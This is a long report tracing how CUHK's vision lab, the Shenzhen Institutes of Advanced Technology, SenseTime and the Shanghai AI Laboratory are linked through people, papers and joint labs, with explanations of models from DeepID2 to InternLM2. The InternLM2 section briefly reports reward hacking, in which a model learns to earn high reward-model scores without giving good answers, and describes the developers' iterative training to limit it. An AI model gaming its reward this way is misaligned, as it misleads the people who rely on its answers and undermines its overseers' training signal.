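# The Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology and their links to SenseTime and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

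## The Hong Kong laboratory and the Shenzhen institute, 2001 to 2014

Despite its plural name, the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology (SIAT) is a single state research institute in Shenzhen, the Chinese city that borders Hong Kong. It belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), a national body founded in 1949 that runs more than a hundred research institutes. Much of SIAT's work is in medicine, biology and materials, but it also has a computer vision group with ties to SenseTime, an AI company first known for face recognition, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that makes the Intern family of models.

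Two researchers account for most of those ties. Tang Xiao'ou ran a laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), held a post at SIAT, and co-founded SenseTime in October 2014. Qiao Yu built the vision group at SIAT and later became a lead scientist in Shanghai.

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from pictures and video, such as whose face a photograph shows. The dominant method is now deep learning, which adjusts the weights of a many-layered network until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Engineers therefore no longer have to specify by hand which features of a picture matter.

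### SIAT's founders and CUHK's role

SIAT's website dates its founding to February 2006 and names three founders: CAS, the Shenzhen city government and CUHK. SIAT has not always included CUHK. *中国科学院深圳先进技术研究院2008年应届毕业生招聘启事*, a recruitment notice for students graduating in 2008 with an upload date of 2021, names only CAS and the city. *深圳先进技术研究院2021年非全日制电子信息硕士招生简章*, a brochure for part-time master's students, names the same two. *中国科学院深圳先进技术研究院2022年硕士研究生招生简章*, the general master's brochure for the following year, names all three.

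The recruitment notice shows that CUHK was closely involved in the new institute, whatever CUHK's legal standing there. SIAT then had two research institutes. One, for "advanced integration technology" (robotics, electronics, computing), carried the names of both CAS and CUHK. The other, for biomedical engineering, had the support of CAS, CUHK and the city. CUHK professors headed at least four of the integration institute's eleven centres and laboratories, covering robotics, medical devices, precision engineering and speech technology. SIAT also described a scheme for the biomedical institute that let researchers hold posts at both SIAT and CUHK.

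So from the start, it was normal for a Hong Kong professor to hold a second job at SIAT. But the notice lists no multimedia group and mentions neither Tang nor Qiao. SIAT was recruiting in computer vision, but for its robotics centre and a few other units.

SIAT has since grown large. SIAT counted 2,612 staff and 2,323 students in June 2026, and it remains the only CAS institute in Shenzhen.

### Tang Xiao'ou's posts in Hong Kong and Shenzhen

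The institute's expertise in computer vision came from Hong Kong. Tang received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1996, joined CUHK's Department of Information Engineering in 1998 and founded the CUHK Multimedia Laboratory in 2001, according to the obituary CUHK published after his death in December 2023. Wang Xiaogang arrived as a student in 2001, later earned a doctorate at MIT and returned to CUHK in 2009 to teach.

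In a longer memorial article, CUHK quotes Wang as saying that Tang told the group in 2012 to move its research to deep learning. The university counts 14 deep learning papers from the laboratory at the two main vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV, between 2011 and 2013, and says this was nearly half the world total. The count is CUHK's own and starts a year before the switch Wang remembers, but it suggests how small the field still was.

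The fullest record of Tang's posts is a Chinese-language CV on the academic directory X-MOL, *汤晓鸥*, though it is a third party's copy and its dates need some caution. According to the CV, Tang became a full professor at CUHK in March 2005 and in the same month took charge of the visual computing group at Microsoft Research Asia, which he led until January 2008. His CUHK faculty page, *TANG Xiaoou, Sean*, gives the same years for the Microsoft post. In January 2009 he became a researcher at SIAT, a rank that corresponds to full professor in the CAS system. He kept his Hong Kong professorship during both the Microsoft and SIAT appointments, and he sat on the executive committee of CUHK's engineering faculty from 2010 to 2016.

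Tang's SIAT appointment most likely came through the dual-appointment scheme, although SIAT described that scheme only for the biomedical institute. Mainland research money came with the appointment or after it. According to his CV, Tang led a Guangdong provincial research team in robotics and intelligent information technology from January 2011 to December 2015, with matching funds from Shenzhen, and a Shenzhen key laboratory for machine vision and pattern recognition from July 2012 to July 2014. A SIAT position probably made it easier for a Hong Kong professor to lead such projects.

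Two biographies give Tang the more senior title of Associate Director of SIAT. One is the speaker's biography for a 2019 CUHK talk, *Living with AI for a Day*, and the other is an undated biography from GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Neither dates the appointment. Both introduce Tang as the founder of SenseTime, so they were written after October 2014, and GIC's mentions a prize from 2015. His CV, which includes publications up to 2020, lists researcher as his only SIAT post. The biographies therefore support the title for 2019 and for some point after 2014, but its start and end dates are unknown, and they do not show that Tang helped run SIAT before he founded the company.

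### Qiao Yu's route to Shenzhen

Qiao's career is less well documented. The entry for *Yu Qiao 0001* in dblp, a standard computer science bibliography, lists a doctorate from the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo in 2006, a former affiliation with the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Information Science and Technology, and then SIAT, but gives a date only for the doctorate.

LabIndex's *Yu Qiao (乔宇)*, an unofficial profile, lists Qiao as a postdoctoral researcher at the CUHK Multimedia Laboratory in 2006 and 2007. It also lists him as the later founder of a SIAT laboratory of the same name, which it describes as "a satellite of CUHK's Multimedia Laboratory". If those dates are right, he probably worked in Hong Kong first, then at the University of Tokyo, then in Shenzhen. But LabIndex is the only source for the Hong Kong stay, and even if Qiao was there, he may have seen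 little of Tang, who was at Microsoft throughout that period.

The date he joined SIAT can only be estimated. The recruitment notice, whose latest dated event is from March 2007, lists no group like his, which suggests he arrived later. It names unit heads and some senior staff, though, so a junior researcher could be missing from it. LabIndex dates his Lu Jiaxi award, a CAS prize for young researchers, to 2012, so he was very probably employed by CAS by then. A 2024 speaker's biography from HKU, the University of Hong Kong, confirms the award but gives no year. It describes his research as action recognition in video, large-scale face recognition and scene recognition, which is close to what Tang's students were doing in Hong Kong.

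### DeepID2

In June 2014, four months before SenseTime's founding, Tang listed both of his affiliations on a face recognition paper. *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification* (Sun, Wang and Tang, 2014) presented DeepID2, a system for face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. This is hard because pose, lighting, age and expression can make two pictures of one person differ more than pictures of two different people.

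The basic network takes a small colour crop of a face, 55 by 47 pixels in the standard case, and passes it through four convolutional layers, which pick up local patterns first and larger ones later. It outputs a list of 160 numbers, and the system compares two faces by comparing their lists. Sun and colleagues used two training signals to make the lists reflect who the person is and little else.

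The identification signal trains the network to separate people by having it classify each photograph as one of 8,192 known people. The loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the right person. Reducing it requires features that distinguish thousands of faces at once. However, two quite different sets of feature values can lead to the same correct name, so this signal doesn't force two pictures of one person to have similar features. That becomes a problem with new faces, which are not among the people the network was trained to identify.

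The verification signal pulls pictures of the same person together. It works on pairs. If *f*ᵢ and *f*ⱼ are the lists for two photographs, the loss is

$$
\text{Verif}(f_i,f_j)=
\begin{cases}
\tfrac12\,\lVert f_i-f_j\rVert^2 & \text{same person}\\[4pt]
\tfrac12\,\max\left(0,\;m-\lVert f_i-f_j\rVert\right)^2 & \text{different people}
\end{cases}
$$

where ‖*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ‖ is the ordinary distance between the lists and *m* is a margin. A same-person pair costs something at any distance above zero. A different-person pair costs something only when it is closer than *m*. Suppose the margin is 10. Two strangers at distance 7 incur a loss of ½ × 3² = 4.5, and at distance 12 they incur none, while two pictures of one person at distance 7 incur ½ × 7² = 24.5.

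Sun and colleagues kept resetting the margin *m* to whatever threshold gave the fewest verification errors on recent training pairs. Ordinary training would only shrink the margin, since a smaller margin always means a smaller loss.

A weight, λ, sets the balance between the identification and verification signals. When λ is zero, only identification counts and the lists for one person's pictures vary widely, while at very large values only verification counts and different people become hard to tell apart. Values in between gave the best results. To see which part of the pair loss mattered, the researchers trained a single network on the whole face with different versions of the loss, always alongside the identification signal. They scored each version by plain distance and again with Joint Bayesian, a statistical model that estimates how likely two lists are to come from one person.

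| Pair loss used in training | Accuracy, plain distance | Accuracy, Joint Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.43% | 92.73% |
| Only pushes different people apart | 86.23% | 92.98% |
| Only pulls the same person together | 94.43% | 94.87% |
| Both | 94.95% | 95.12% |

Nearly all the gain came from pulling together the features of images of the same person. The identification signal already separated different people, and it did so more accurately as the researchers raised the number of identities from 32 to 8,192.

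The training photographs came from a collection of 202,599 pictures of 10,177 celebrities. The networks were trained on pictures of 8,192 of these people, and the other 1,985 were used for tuning and for fitting the comparison model. The networks were tested on Labeled Faces in the Wild, then the standard benchmark, which involves judging whether the two photographs in each of 6,000 pairs show the same person. None of the people in the benchmark appeared in the training set.

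For the final system, Sun and colleagues trained 200 networks on different patches of the face, chose the 25 most useful patches, and reached 98.97% accuracy. They repeated the selection six more times on the remaining patches and combined the seven resulting scores, which raised accuracy to 99.15%.

The abstract describes this as a 67% cut in the error rate compared with the best earlier deep learning result. That result was 97.45%, from the same three researchers' previous system, so the error rate fell from 2.55% to 0.85%, or from 153 mistakes to 51 on 6,000 pairs. The choice of baseline makes the improvement look somewhat larger. GaussianFace, a method outside deep learning that Tang had also co-developed, had already reached 98.52%, and the cut compared with that is about 43%.

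People scored 99.20% on the same benchmark, or about 48 mistakes. They were shown the whole photograph, including the background, while DeepID2 was given only the face. Sun and colleagues fairly called the two "on par". In its memorial article, CUHK goes further and credits Tang's team with the first algorithm to exceed human ability, in 2014. DeepID2's score does not support that claim on this comparison, since it was below the human score, though by only three pairs.

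### What the affiliation line proves

Tang's affiliations on the paper are CUHK's Department of Information Engineering and SIAT. Sun's only affiliation is the same CUHK department, and Wang's is CUHK's Department of Electronic Engineering. All three give CUHK email addresses.

In June 2014, Tang presented himself to other scientists as a member of SIAT through the affiliation printed on the paper. This is good evidence of a formal tie, and it supports the CV, which lists him there from 2009. The paper comes from Tang himself, while the CV is a copy on someone else's website.

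This affiliation is poor evidence of where the work took place, because researchers with two posts often list both on every paper, wherever they wrote it. The evidence about the system's development points to Hong Kong. Wang, who led the face recognition research, recalled in CUHK's article that Tang rented hundreds of processors and that the team spent several months on the algorithms. Wang also recalled that Facebook had samples from 7.5 million people against the team's 200,000, though the latter figure matches the number of photographs in the training collection, not the number of people. The account does not mention Shenzhen. It comes from a university's tribute to its own professor, and CUHK had little reason to share the credit, but the other two authors' affiliations are consistent with it.

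The line also does not show who paid for the work, and the paper has no funding note. Tang's Guangdong and Shenzhen grants were running while the team did the work, and his CV lists DeepID2 among his publications but does not connect it to a particular grant. Mainland public money may have supported DeepID2, but the only reason to think so is that the dates overlap.

A missing affiliation is also weak evidence that someone did not work at an institution. CUHK's faculty page for Tang and its obituary of him both omit SIAT, although he had signed papers as a member of it.

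## Papers, people and a joint laboratory shared with SenseTime, 2014 to 2020

### SenseTime's founders

Tang and three colleagues founded SenseTime in October 2014. The company's 2021 prospectus for its Hong Kong listing names the three as Xu Li, who became chief executive, Wang Xiaogang and Xu Bing. Wang was Tang's co-author on DeepID2. Xu Bing was still at the CUHK laboratory, whose alumni list, MMLab's *People / Alumni*, lists him as a doctoral student from 2012 to 2016 and describes him as a co-founder. Xu Li is not on that list, because he took his doctorate in a different CUHK department, computer science.

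All four founders therefore came through CUHK, and none of them left a job at SIAT to start the company. Only Tang had a SIAT post, and he later rose to its leadership team. SIAT's *Annual Report 2019* lists him as one of four vice-presidents and CUHK as the institution he came from, which confirms his title of Associate Director for 2019. A founder and the largest shareholder of SenseTime was thus helping to lead a state institute while it ran a laboratory with his company. There is no record of whether he had any part in SIAT's side of the agreement.

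### The joint laboratory

SIAT and SenseTime announced their Joint Laboratory for Future Vision Technology (未来视觉技术联合实验室) on 25 January 2019, but a paper from September 2018 already listed the "SIAT-SenseTime Joint Lab" as the address of three of its authors. The two sides may have formalised a looser arrangement in 2019, or they may have relaunched an existing laboratory.

Each side's contribution to the joint laboratory is much harder to establish. SIAT's annual report mentions SenseTime only four times, briefly, and gives no budget, staff numbers, equipment, data or patent terms for the laboratory. Joint laboratories were routine at SIAT, which set up 26 with companies in 2019, bringing its total to more than 100. SIAT did, however, single out SenseTime and Huawei by name in its summary of the year's industrial work. Joint laboratories accounted for half of that year's commissioned contracts,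 which were worth over 160 million yuan in total. Spread evenly over the 26 new laboratories, that half would be about 3 million yuan each, but SenseTime's share could have been far from the average.

The best evidence of actual joint work is a second prize for technology development in Shenzhen's 2019 science awards, which SIAT said went to work from the SenseTime laboratory. The matching entry in SIAT's awards table is a project on understanding complex video, credited to Qiao Yu, Yan Junjie, Wang Limin, Peng Xiaojiang, Wang Yali and Zhao Rui. The table doesn't give their employers, but MMLab lists Zhao as an executive research director at SenseTime, and Yan was a SenseTime research executive who later founded the AI company MiniMax. The same six people also won a second prize in the Wu Wenjun awards, a national prize for AI, for a closely related project. The awards don't show how the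 six divided the work, but senior people from both organisations claimed credit for one project, which is stronger evidence than a shared name on a paper.

### ESRGAN

The 2018 paper with the joint laboratory's name on it, *ESRGAN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues), is about super-resolution, the task of turning a small image into a larger, sharper one. It enlarged images fourfold in each direction. The small image lacks fine detail, so the network has to invent plausible detail. If training penalises only pixel errors, the safest output is an average of the plausible textures, which looks too smooth.

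An earlier system, SRGAN, dealt with this by training two networks against each other. A generator produces the enlarged image, and a discriminator learns to tell generated images from real photographs. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. SRGAN's images were sharper but often had ugly artefacts, and Wang and colleagues changed three parts of the system.

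They first rebuilt the generator from 23 densely connected blocks and removed batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network using statistics from the training images. The rescaling tended to cause artefacts when test images differed from the training images, especially in deep networks.

Next they changed the discriminator's question. SRGAN's discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real, *σ*(*C*(*x*)), where *C* is the network's raw score and *σ* squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. ESRGAN's discriminator estimates whether a real image *x*ᵣ is more realistic than the average fake *x*_f:

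$$
D(x_r,x_f)=\sigma\big(C(x_r)-\mathbb{E}[C(x_f)]\big)
$$

SRGAN's discriminator gives a real photograph with a raw score of 2 a final score of 0.88, however good the generated images are. ESRGAN's discriminator gives it 0.88 if the generated images have an average raw score of 0, but only 0.5 if their average is 2. ESRGAN's generator learns from both real and generated images because both enter its loss, and in tests this produced sharper edges and more detailed textures.

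The third change was to the perceptual loss, which compares the generated image with the true one through the features that an image classification network extracts from them. SRGAN compared features after the network had set all negative values to zero. For a picture of a baboon, only 11.17% of the neurons in one deep layer were still active after this step, which left little to compare. Wang and colleagues compared the features before this step, which also fixed a mismatch in brightness.

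They entered a variant of the system in the PIRM 2018 contest, which scored images with

$$
\text{perceptual index}=\tfrac12\big((10-\text{Ma})+\text{NIQE}\big)
$$

where Ma and NIQE are automatic measures of image quality and a lower index is better. The contest had three regions with different limits on pixel error. ESRGAN came first in region 3, which had the loosest limit, and had the best index overall. The abstract simply says it won the challenge and leaves the region to a footnote. Neither measure compares the output with the true image, so the contest rewarded convincing texture even where the texture was wrong. That suits photographs better than, say, medical scans.

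Users who want fewer invented details can blend the finished network's weights with those of a version trained only on pixel error. Dong Chao, one of the SIAT authors, pursued a similar aim in 2019 with AdaFM. According to SIAT's annual report, AdaFM lets a user adjust a trained network between two levels of restoration by changing one coefficient.

ESRGAN lists nine authors. Wang Xintao, Yu Ke and Tang gave their affiliation as the CUHK-SenseTime Joint Lab, a parallel laboratory in Hong Kong that Lin Dahua of CUHK directed. Wu Shixiang, Dong and Qiao gave theirs as the SIAT-SenseTime lab. The other three were at CUHK's Shenzhen campus, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. All six joint-laboratory authors gave university or institute email addresses rather than SenseTime ones. Tang did not list SIAT, although he had on DeepID2.

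### Center loss and temporal segment networks

Qiao's group had already published two widely used methods at ECCV, a leading computer vision conference, in 2016, without SenseTime's name on either paper.

Center loss is a way to train face recognition networks. It came from Wen Yandong, Zhang Kaipeng, Li Zhifeng and Qiao, and it simplifies DeepID2's way of pulling together the features of one person's photographs, which worked on pairs. Ten photographs of one person make 45 pairs, and someone has to decide which pairs to train on. Center loss instead keeps one centre for each person, which follows the average of that person's features, and penalises each photograph's distance from it:

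$$
L=L_S+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert x_i-c_{y_i}\rVert^2
$$

Here *L*_S is the ordinary classification loss, *m* is the number of photographs in a training batch, *x*ᵢ is the list of features for photograph *i*, and *c*_{yᵢ} is the centre for the person in that photograph. Ten photographs now need only ten distances. The centres shift during training because the features they summarise keep changing.

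The weight *λ* balances the two terms, as in DeepID2. If the distance penalty were the only term, the network could reduce it to zero by giving every face the same features.

On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the benchmark that DeepID2 used, a single network trained this way scored 99.28%, or about 43 mistakes on 6,000 pairs. The same network trained with only the classification loss scored 97.37%, or about 158 mistakes. Only the loss changed between these two results, so they show its effect more clearly than a comparison with DeepID2 does. DeepID2 had made 51 mistakes, but the center loss network was trained on 700,000 photographs, more than three times as many, so part of its improvement over DeepID2 came from the extra data. In 2019 the same four researchers published a longer journal version, which SIAT listed among its results for the year.

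All four listed a Shenzhen key laboratory at SIAT as their affiliation on the 2016 paper, and Qiao also listed CUHK. The laboratory's name, Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, is similar to that of the one Tang led until 2014, according to his CV, and the two are probably the same.

Temporal segment networks (TSN) recognise actions in video. Most earlier networks used single frames or short runs of frames, which can be misleading. For example, a few frames from the start of a long jump look like a sprint. Processing every frame would fix this but take too much computing, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

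TSN splits the whole video into *K* equal segments, usually three, and takes one short snippet at random from each. The same network scores every snippet, and the method then combines the scores, most simply by averaging:

$$
\bar{s}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}F(T_k;W)
$$

*T*ₖ is the snippet from segment *k*, *F* is the network and *W* its weights. Training applies the loss to the combined score *s̄*, not to each snippet separately, so a snippet of the run-up doesn't have to look like a long jump by itself, as long as the three together do. Because the number of snippets is fixed, training on a long video takes no more computation than training on a short one. TSN reached 94.2% on UCF101, a benchmark with 101 kinds of action, and 69.4% on the harder HMDB51.

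TSN has seven authors, with affiliations at ETH Zurich, CUHK and SIAT. Qiao and Wang Zhe listed SIAT. Tang listed only CUHK, two years after he had founded SenseTime. The first author, Wang Limin, had finished his doctorate at the CUHK laboratory in 2015 and moved to Zurich. He is also one of the six people named on SIAT's 2019 prize, so the prizewinning video project with SenseTime probably grew out of this earlier academic work.

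### Who moved where

Papers show who worked together, but a pipeline would involve people changing jobs. The fullest source on those moves is MMLab's alumni list, which includes seven people who went from the CUHK laboratory to SIAT.

| Person | At the CUHK laboratory | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Li Zhifeng | Doctorate, 2001–2006 | Postdoctoral posts at CUHK and Michigan State, then SIAT, then Tencent |
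| Qiao Yu | Postdoctoral fellow, 2006–2007 | University of Tokyo, then SIAT |
| Chen Shifeng | Doctorate, 2005–2008 | SIAT |
| Xu Chunjing | Research assistant from 2005, doctorate in 2009 | SIAT, then Huawei |
| Zhang Wei | Doctorate, 2007–2010 | SIAT |
| Dong Chao | Doctorate, 2012–2016 | SIAT |
| Shi Wu | Doctorate, 2015–2019 | SIAT, as a postdoctoral researcher |

Qiao's entry confirms that he worked at the CUHK laboratory in 2006 and 2007, for which LabIndex had been the only source, and that he went to Tokyo before Shenzhen. Chen's entry records that he joined a "Multimedia Lab" at SIAT in 2008. This suggests that the Shenzhen group existed before Tang's appointment there in January 2009, unless "Multimedia Lab" is a later name for the group Chen joined.

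Li Zhifeng is the clearest case of a researcher moving from SIAT to industry. He was a professor there when he co-wrote the center loss paper in 2016, and he was at Tencent's AI laboratory by January 2019. Li and Xu Chunjing, who went to Huawei, both chose companies other than SenseTime.

Dong moved in the opposite direction, from SenseTime to SIAT. MMLab's entry lists nothing between his doctorate and SIAT, but according to biographies in his later journal papers, he led SenseTime's super-resolution group from 2016 to 2018. He had already helped to start the field with SRCNN, an early deep learning method for super-resolution, so his move probably explains why the SIAT laboratory took up super-resolution.

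No one on the list moved directly from SIAT to SenseTime. Liu Jianbo came closest, taking a master's degree at SIAT and then a doctorate at CUHK from 2018 to 2023 before joining SenseTime. The Wang Zhe who co-wrote the TSN paper at SIAT is probably not the Wang Zhe on MMLab's list at SenseTime, who was a doctoral student at CUHK from 2012 to 2017.

Far more people moved to SenseTime from CUHK itself. MMLab lists SenseTime as the current employer of 21 alumni, 17 of whom had left the laboratory by 2020. Others went elsewhere, including ESRGAN's first two authors, Wang Xintao and Yu Ke, who both did their doctorates in the laboratory and went to Tencent.

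These cases fit a pattern in which the Hong Kong laboratory supplied people to both SIAT and SenseTime, and the two then worked together partly because their staff already knew each other. They don't support the idea of a regular movement of people from SIAT to SenseTime. The main weakness of this evidence is that MMLab only tracks its own alumni, so a student who trained at SIAT and went straight to SenseTime without studying in Hong Kong would not appear. The joint laboratory might well have led to such moves. SIAT publishes no comparable list in its annual report, so direct moves may be more common than the single indirect case suggests.

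### US restrictions on SenseTime

On 7 October 2019 the US Commerce Department added SenseTime and 27 other Chinese organisations to its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, and for most items the department refuses by default. The department said it listed the 28 because they had taken part in human rights abuses in Xinjiang, through China's campaign of repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. Most of the others were public security bodies in Xinjiang, but they also included SenseTime's rivals Megvii and Yitu.

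SenseTime replied that it was deeply disappointed. It said it obeyed the law wherever it operated, was developing a code of ethics for AI, and would work with the authorities to resolve the matter. It had sold its share in a Xinjiang security venture that April. Neither the statement nor the sale directly answered the charge, which concerned what its technology had been used for.

SIAT was not among the 28. Its annual report for 2019 covers events up to late December, more than two months after the US decision, and still presents the SenseTime laboratory and its prize as successes.

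In December 2021 the US Treasury went further and barred Americans from investing in SenseTime. It said that a Shenzhen subsidiary had developed face recognition software that could determine a person's ethnicity and focused particularly on identifying Uyghurs. SenseTime called the accusations unfounded. It postponed its share sale, excluded US investors from it, and listed in Hong Kong on 30 December.

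## Qiao Yu's move and the Shanghai laboratory's Intern models, 2020 to 2026

### The Shanghai laboratory and its directors

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in July 2020. Tang Xiao'ou was its director until he died on 15 December 2023, aged 55. He helped found the city's AI laboratories, according to the Shanghai government's *SenseTime founder Tang Xiao'ou passes away* (2023). SenseTime's obituary, *Passing Away of Prof. Tang Xiao’ou* (2023), also lists him as director of the Pujiang Lab. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory use "pjlab" email addresses, so the two names probably refer to one organisation or two closely linked ones.

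Tang held senior posts at both SIAT and the Shanghai laboratory, which both worked with his company, but in Shanghai he ran the whole institute.

His successor, Zhou Bowen, became director and chief scientist on 1 April 2024, according to *Bowen Zhou*, a Tsinghua University staff profile that lists no post for him at SIAT, CUHK or SenseTime. He had worked at IBM from 2003 to 2017, where his posts included chief scientist of the Watson Group, and then ran cloud computing and AI at the online retailer JD.com until November 2021. A month later he founded an AI company, Frontis.ai, a role the profile lists as current.

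### When Qiao moved

Qiao Yu had joined the Shanghai laboratory by January 2022, when a paper listed him as affiliated with both the laboratory and SIAT. The laboratory opened in July 2020, so he almost certainly joined between those dates. No biography gives a more precise date.

The 2024 speaker's biography from HKU gives his Shanghai titles as lead scientist and assistant to the director, which suggests that he helped manage the laboratory as well as running a research group. It does not mention SIAT, but it lists his selection for the Hundred Talents Program, a Chinese Academy of Sciences recruitment scheme. Qiao clearly kept some position at SIAT after he started in Shanghai, but the paper gives only the affiliation, so his SIAT title in those years is uncertain.

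### UniFormer

The January 2022 paper shows how many institutions one piece of work could involve during the transition. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *UniFormer*, presented a network for recognising what happens in a video. Its seven authors came from five institutions:

| Author | Affiliation |
|---|---|
| Li Kunchang | SIAT, University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
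| Wang Yali | SIAT |
| Gao Peng | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Song Guanglu, Liu Yu | SenseTime Research |
| Li Hongsheng | CUHK |
| Qiao Yu | SIAT, Shanghai AI Laboratory |

The SIAT address includes the SIAT-SenseTime Joint Lab, so SIAT researchers were still using that name a month after the US Treasury's investment ban. The two lead authors, Li Kunchang and Wang Yali, gave SIAT email addresses, while Qiao, the corresponding author, gave his Shanghai address. This suggests that the daily work was in Shenzhen and that Qiao's main office had moved to Shanghai, though email addresses are weak evidence for either.

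The paper continued the Shenzhen group's work on video. Temporal segment networks had reduced the computation needed for long videos by sampling a few snippets, while UniFormer reduces the computation needed for each clip. A transformer, the type of network behind most current AI models, divides the clip into small blocks called tokens and normally compares every token with every other. For a clip with 20,000 tokens, that takes 400 million comparisons per layer. Li and colleagues found that an existing video transformer ended up using only a token's close neighbours in the early layers, so most of the comparisons in those layers are wasted.

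They therefore used two rules for how much token *i* draws on token *j*:

$$
A^{\text{local}}_{ij}=a_{i-j},\qquad
A^{\text{global}}_{ij}=\frac{e^{Q(x_i)^{T}K(x_j)}}{\sum_{j'}e^{Q(x_i)^{T}K(x_{j'})}}
$$

The early layers use the local rule, in which the weight *a* depends only on the position of *j* relative to *i* and applies only within a block of 5 × 5 × 5 tokens in space and time. Each token now has 125 weights, or 2.5 million for the whole clip in the example, and the network finds them without comparing contents. The later layers use the global rule, in which *Q* and *K* are learned transformations and tokens with matching contents influence each other at any distance. The network has shrunk the clip by then, so full comparison takes much less computation.

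On Kinetics-400, a benchmark of human actions, the small UniFormer reached 80.8% accuracy with 167 billion operations per video. TimeSformer, the transformer the researchers had examined, needed 7,140 billion for 80.7%. The best convolutional networks already needed far fewer operations than TimeSformer, and one of them, MoViNet-A5, reached 80.9% with 281 billion. UniFormer therefore used about 40% fewer operations than its strongest rival, while the paper emphasises a reduction of tenfold or more.

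### From video to models that read images and text

The Shanghai laboratory built its own vision models alongside this work. It produced INTERN, a general vision model, with SenseTime in 2021. Later it produced a line of video models and InternVL, which handles images and text together. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern Large Models* lists InternVL separately from InternLM, the language series. The separation matters for judging SIAT's influence because Qiao's group in Shenzhen was known for image and video recognition, not language.

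*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), the report on a later model in the family, describes one way to turn images into something a language model can process. An image encoder converts the picture into a series of visual tokens, each a list of numbers, with more tokens for larger pictures. A small network called a projector then converts each list into the form the language model uses for words, so the model can process a question and a picture as one sequence.

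The encoder learns from about 300 million captioned pictures. Training rewards similar features for a picture and its own caption, and penalises similar features for a picture and the wrong captions. DeepID2 had used much the same principle in 2014, with a second photograph of the same person in place of the caption. Many groups have used this kind of training, so the resemblance doesn't show that one came from the other.

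The laboratory also used InternVL to help produce the training data for its science models. Captions in scientific papers often discuss what a figure means without describing what is in it, so a 241-billion-parameter InternVL model wrote new descriptions of scientific figures. A second model described the other pictures. Together they produced about 270 billion tokens of text and images for training *Intern-S1-Pro*.

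### How the laboratory trained InternLM2

InternLM2 is a language model, and its training drew little on computer vision. In *InternLM2 Technical Report*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) described versions with 1.8, 7 and 20 billion parameters, which anyone could download. They followed the general design of Meta's LLaMA, partly so that existing software would work with the model, and put most of their effort into data and training.

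The team first trained the models to predict the next token, a word or part of one, in 2.0 to 2.6 trillion tokens of English, Chinese and computer code. Web pages made up 86% of the text other than code, by size. The team removed badly formatted pages and near-duplicates, blocked about 13 million unsafe web domains, and trained classifiers to find toxic, pornographic, promotional and incoherent text. They also scored the code for quality, used the best 17% several times in training, and left out the worst 13%.

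This pretraining had three phases:

| Phase | Share of training steps | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Short texts | About 90% | Pieces of up to 4,096 tokens |
| Long texts | About 9% | Half still under 4,096 tokens, the rest up to 32,000 |
| Particular skills | The remainder | 24 billion tokens, about two-thirds on science, technology and mathematics |

Long texts needed a filter of their own, because many long web documents are really unrelated fragments stuck together. The team used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For two consecutive segments *S*₁ and *S*₂, they compared

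$$
\Delta=\text{PPL}(S_2\mid S_1)-\text{PPL}(S_2)
$$

If the second segment has a perplexity of 20 by itself and 15 after the first, the first segment made it easier to predict and the text is probably coherent. A rise to 26 means the first segment made the second harder to predict, and the text should be removed. Using the difference also reduces the effect of the measuring model's biases, since a text that is merely unusual has a high perplexity both times.

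They also changed how the model represents a token's position. The model rotates pairs of numbers, some quickly and some slowly, through an angle that grows with the position. Raising one constant from 50,000 to 1,000,000 made the slowest rotations nearly 20 times slower, which lets the model tell distant positions apart. After training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, InternLM2 could find a planted sentence almost anywhere in a text of 200,000 tokens. This tests retrieval and is only weak evidence that the model can reason over a text of that length.

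The developers then fine-tuned the model on 10 million examples of instructions and good responses, and afterwards used reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this last stage, a reward model learns from human judgements to score answers, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. The standard method has two problems. People want answers to be both helpful and harmless, and these goals can conflict. The language model may also learn to produce answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

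Cai and colleagues handled the conflict with a conditional reward model that can apply different standards to different kinds of request. They repeated the reinforcement learning over three rounds to limit the reward hacking that emerged. They released the models from before and after this stage so that outsiders could measure its effect.

### Who led InternLM2

The title page names the Shanghai laboratory, SenseTime, CUHK and Fudan University in Shanghai, but not SIAT. The first 97 of the 100 authors are listed in roughly alphabetical order, followed by Qiu Xipeng of Fudan, Qiao Yu and Lin Dahua. In this field, the last places usually go to the senior people who led the work, and the final place often goes to the overall leader.

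Lin has the strongest claim. He earned a master's degree at CUHK in 2006 and a doctorate at MIT in 2012, then returned to CUHK to teach. The biography from HKU lists him, like Qiao, as a lead scientist in Shanghai. In 2018 he started OpenMMLab, a widely used collection of open-source vision software. This gave him experience building and releasing large software projects, and InternLM2 required similar work, including a new system for training across thousands of processors.

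Lin was also the most direct link to SenseTime. In a 2019 talk, *New Exploration in Computer Vision*, he introduced himself as a co-founder of the company. SenseTime's prospectus doesn't list him among its four founders, so he may have meant that he joined very early. His HKU biography doesn't mention the company.

Qiu brought expertise in natural language processing, which neither Lin nor Qiao had. Qiao had worked with Lin, the project's leader, since at least 2016, when they co-wrote the temporal segment networks paper. But none of UniFormer's other six authors appears on the InternLM2 author list, which suggests that Qiao did not bring his Shenzhen team to the project.

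Qiao was probably one of three senior leaders, more involved in organisation than in the language methods. This inference rests almost entirely on the order of the names. He may have done much more, or his place in the order may reflect his rank in the laboratory.

### The models for science

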